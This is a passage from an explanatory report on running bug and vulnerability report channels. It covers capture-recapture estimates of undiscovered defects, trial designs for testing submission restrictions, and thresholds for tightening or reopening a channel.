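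Capture-recapture has a mixed record in software inspection, where several people read the same document and list its defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested it on NASA inspections of documents with known defects. The typical estimate was too low. No version worked satisfactorily with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%.

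Attempts to correct the estimates have had mixed results. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, improved them with a correction based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found that adjusting estimates by the errors in past inspections has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. An operator could also plant flaws and count how many the testers find, but planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones.

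*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture-recapture to reports from a crowd of testers, a setting closer to an open channel. A developer that tries this should split its testers into at least four groups, keep the model unchanged while they work, and treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

A count of unfound flaws is also a poor guide to how often users will meet them. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) estimate the chance that the next problem a user meets is new by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 500 users report problems and 15 of those problems appear only once, that chance is about 3%. The calculation needs every duplicate report, so a database that keeps only one record per flaw is not enough.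 The estimate is too high on average, but it isn't always an upper bound, despite the title. In one of their simulations with 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time.

### Run the restriction as a trial

Reports can get better or worse for reasons unrelated to a restriction. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Willy Tarreau, who says that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. It then received around 10 a week, and the increase was AI slop. By April 2026 the list was receiving five to ten a day, and most were correct. If the kernel team had introduced a reputation threshold the previous winter, the threshold might have seemed to cause the improvement.

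A *comparison channel*, which keeps the old rules, helps separate the two. Suppose valid reports fall from 60 to 42 a quarter in the restricted channel but rise from 50 to 55 in the comparison channel. Without the restriction, the first channel would probably also have risen by 10%, to 66. The best estimate of the loss is therefore 24 reports, not 18. The operator should also check whether people moved from one channel to the other, because that would exaggerate the loss.

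A developer with several products could introduce the restriction in one product each quarter, in random order, and compare the results with the products that don't have it yet. A developer with only one product could assign senders to the old or new rules at random. This works badly if people can open new accounts until they get the rules they prefer, so the developer may need to assign whole organisations or verified accounts instead.

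The operator should write down its measures before the trial starts, so that it isn't tempted to choose whichever one improved. The main measure should be the number of valid reports, with severe ones counted separately. The operator should also record review hours, waiting times, missed reports found in audits, and how many regular contributors stop contributing. It should avoid changing anything else during the trial, because the curl project changed its payments and platform together and could not separate their effects.

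The restriction should end on a fixed date, as Wikipedia's article-creation trial did, unless the operator publishes evidence for keeping it. If it ends, a month without it will show whether the old problems return.

Small channels will have trouble measuring a loss of valid reports. In Oyama and colleagues' example, valid severe reports fall by 60%, which can be detected with about 13 reports. Detecting the resulting rise in successful attacks takes about 112 attacks, so waiting for harm is a poor way to judge a restriction. A smaller fall in reports is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall, an operator needs about 150 valid reports under the old rules and 105 under the new ones. A channel that normally receives 60 valid reports a quarter, with half its senders under each set of rules, would need over a year. Several developers could run the same trial together,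 or a small channel could rely more on audits and surveys.

### When to tighten and when to reopen

The thresholds below are illustrative. An operator should set its own from its review costs and the harm that a lost report could cause.

| Measure | Tighten only if | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | The average wait has exceeded four weeks for two months, and more reviewers are not available | The average wait has stayed below one week for two months |
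| Valid share without the restriction | Below 5% | Above 18% |
| Audit of submissions the restriction stopped | No valid reports in the last 100 rechecks | Three valid reports in the last 100, or one severe one |
| Regular contributors who stop | No more than in the comparison channel | At least 20 percentage points more than in the comparison channel |

Tightening should require all four conditions, though the last two apply only once a restriction exists. Any one condition in the last column should be enough to loosen the restriction by one step, such as raising a cap from two open reports to four. These rules favour openness because a lost report is harder to notice than a backlog and may stay hidden until someone gets hurt.

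A backlog alone should not justify tightening a restriction. When most reports to Tarreau's kernel list turned out to be correct, the maintainers brought in more people instead.

The operator has to measure what share of reports would be valid without the restriction, because the restriction is designed to raise that share among accepted reports. It could waive the restriction for a random tenth of submissions and review them to see whether reports have improved enough to reopen the channel. In the example with 400 reports a quarter, reviewing those 40 would take 120 hours.

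The 18% threshold comes from applying the cost formula to a channel where a valid report is worth 40 hours. If a valid report is worth 400 hours, the restriction stops being worthwhile once 2% of reports are valid. A developer that expects reports of severe flaws should therefore reopen the channel much sooner, and the 5% threshold for tightening would be far too high.

The right response to the audit depends on why a valid report failed. If the restriction blocked the report, the operator should loosen the restriction. If a reviewer received the report and wrongly rejected it, the operator should improve the triage first, because letting in more reports would only give that reviewer less time for each one.

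The gap between the thresholds keeps the rules from changing every few weeks. Curl moved its reporting to GitHub and back within about a month, and people who report flaws only occasionally may not keep up with such changes. An operator could review the figures quarterly and announce ordinary changes a month ahead, but should act on a severe missed report immediately.
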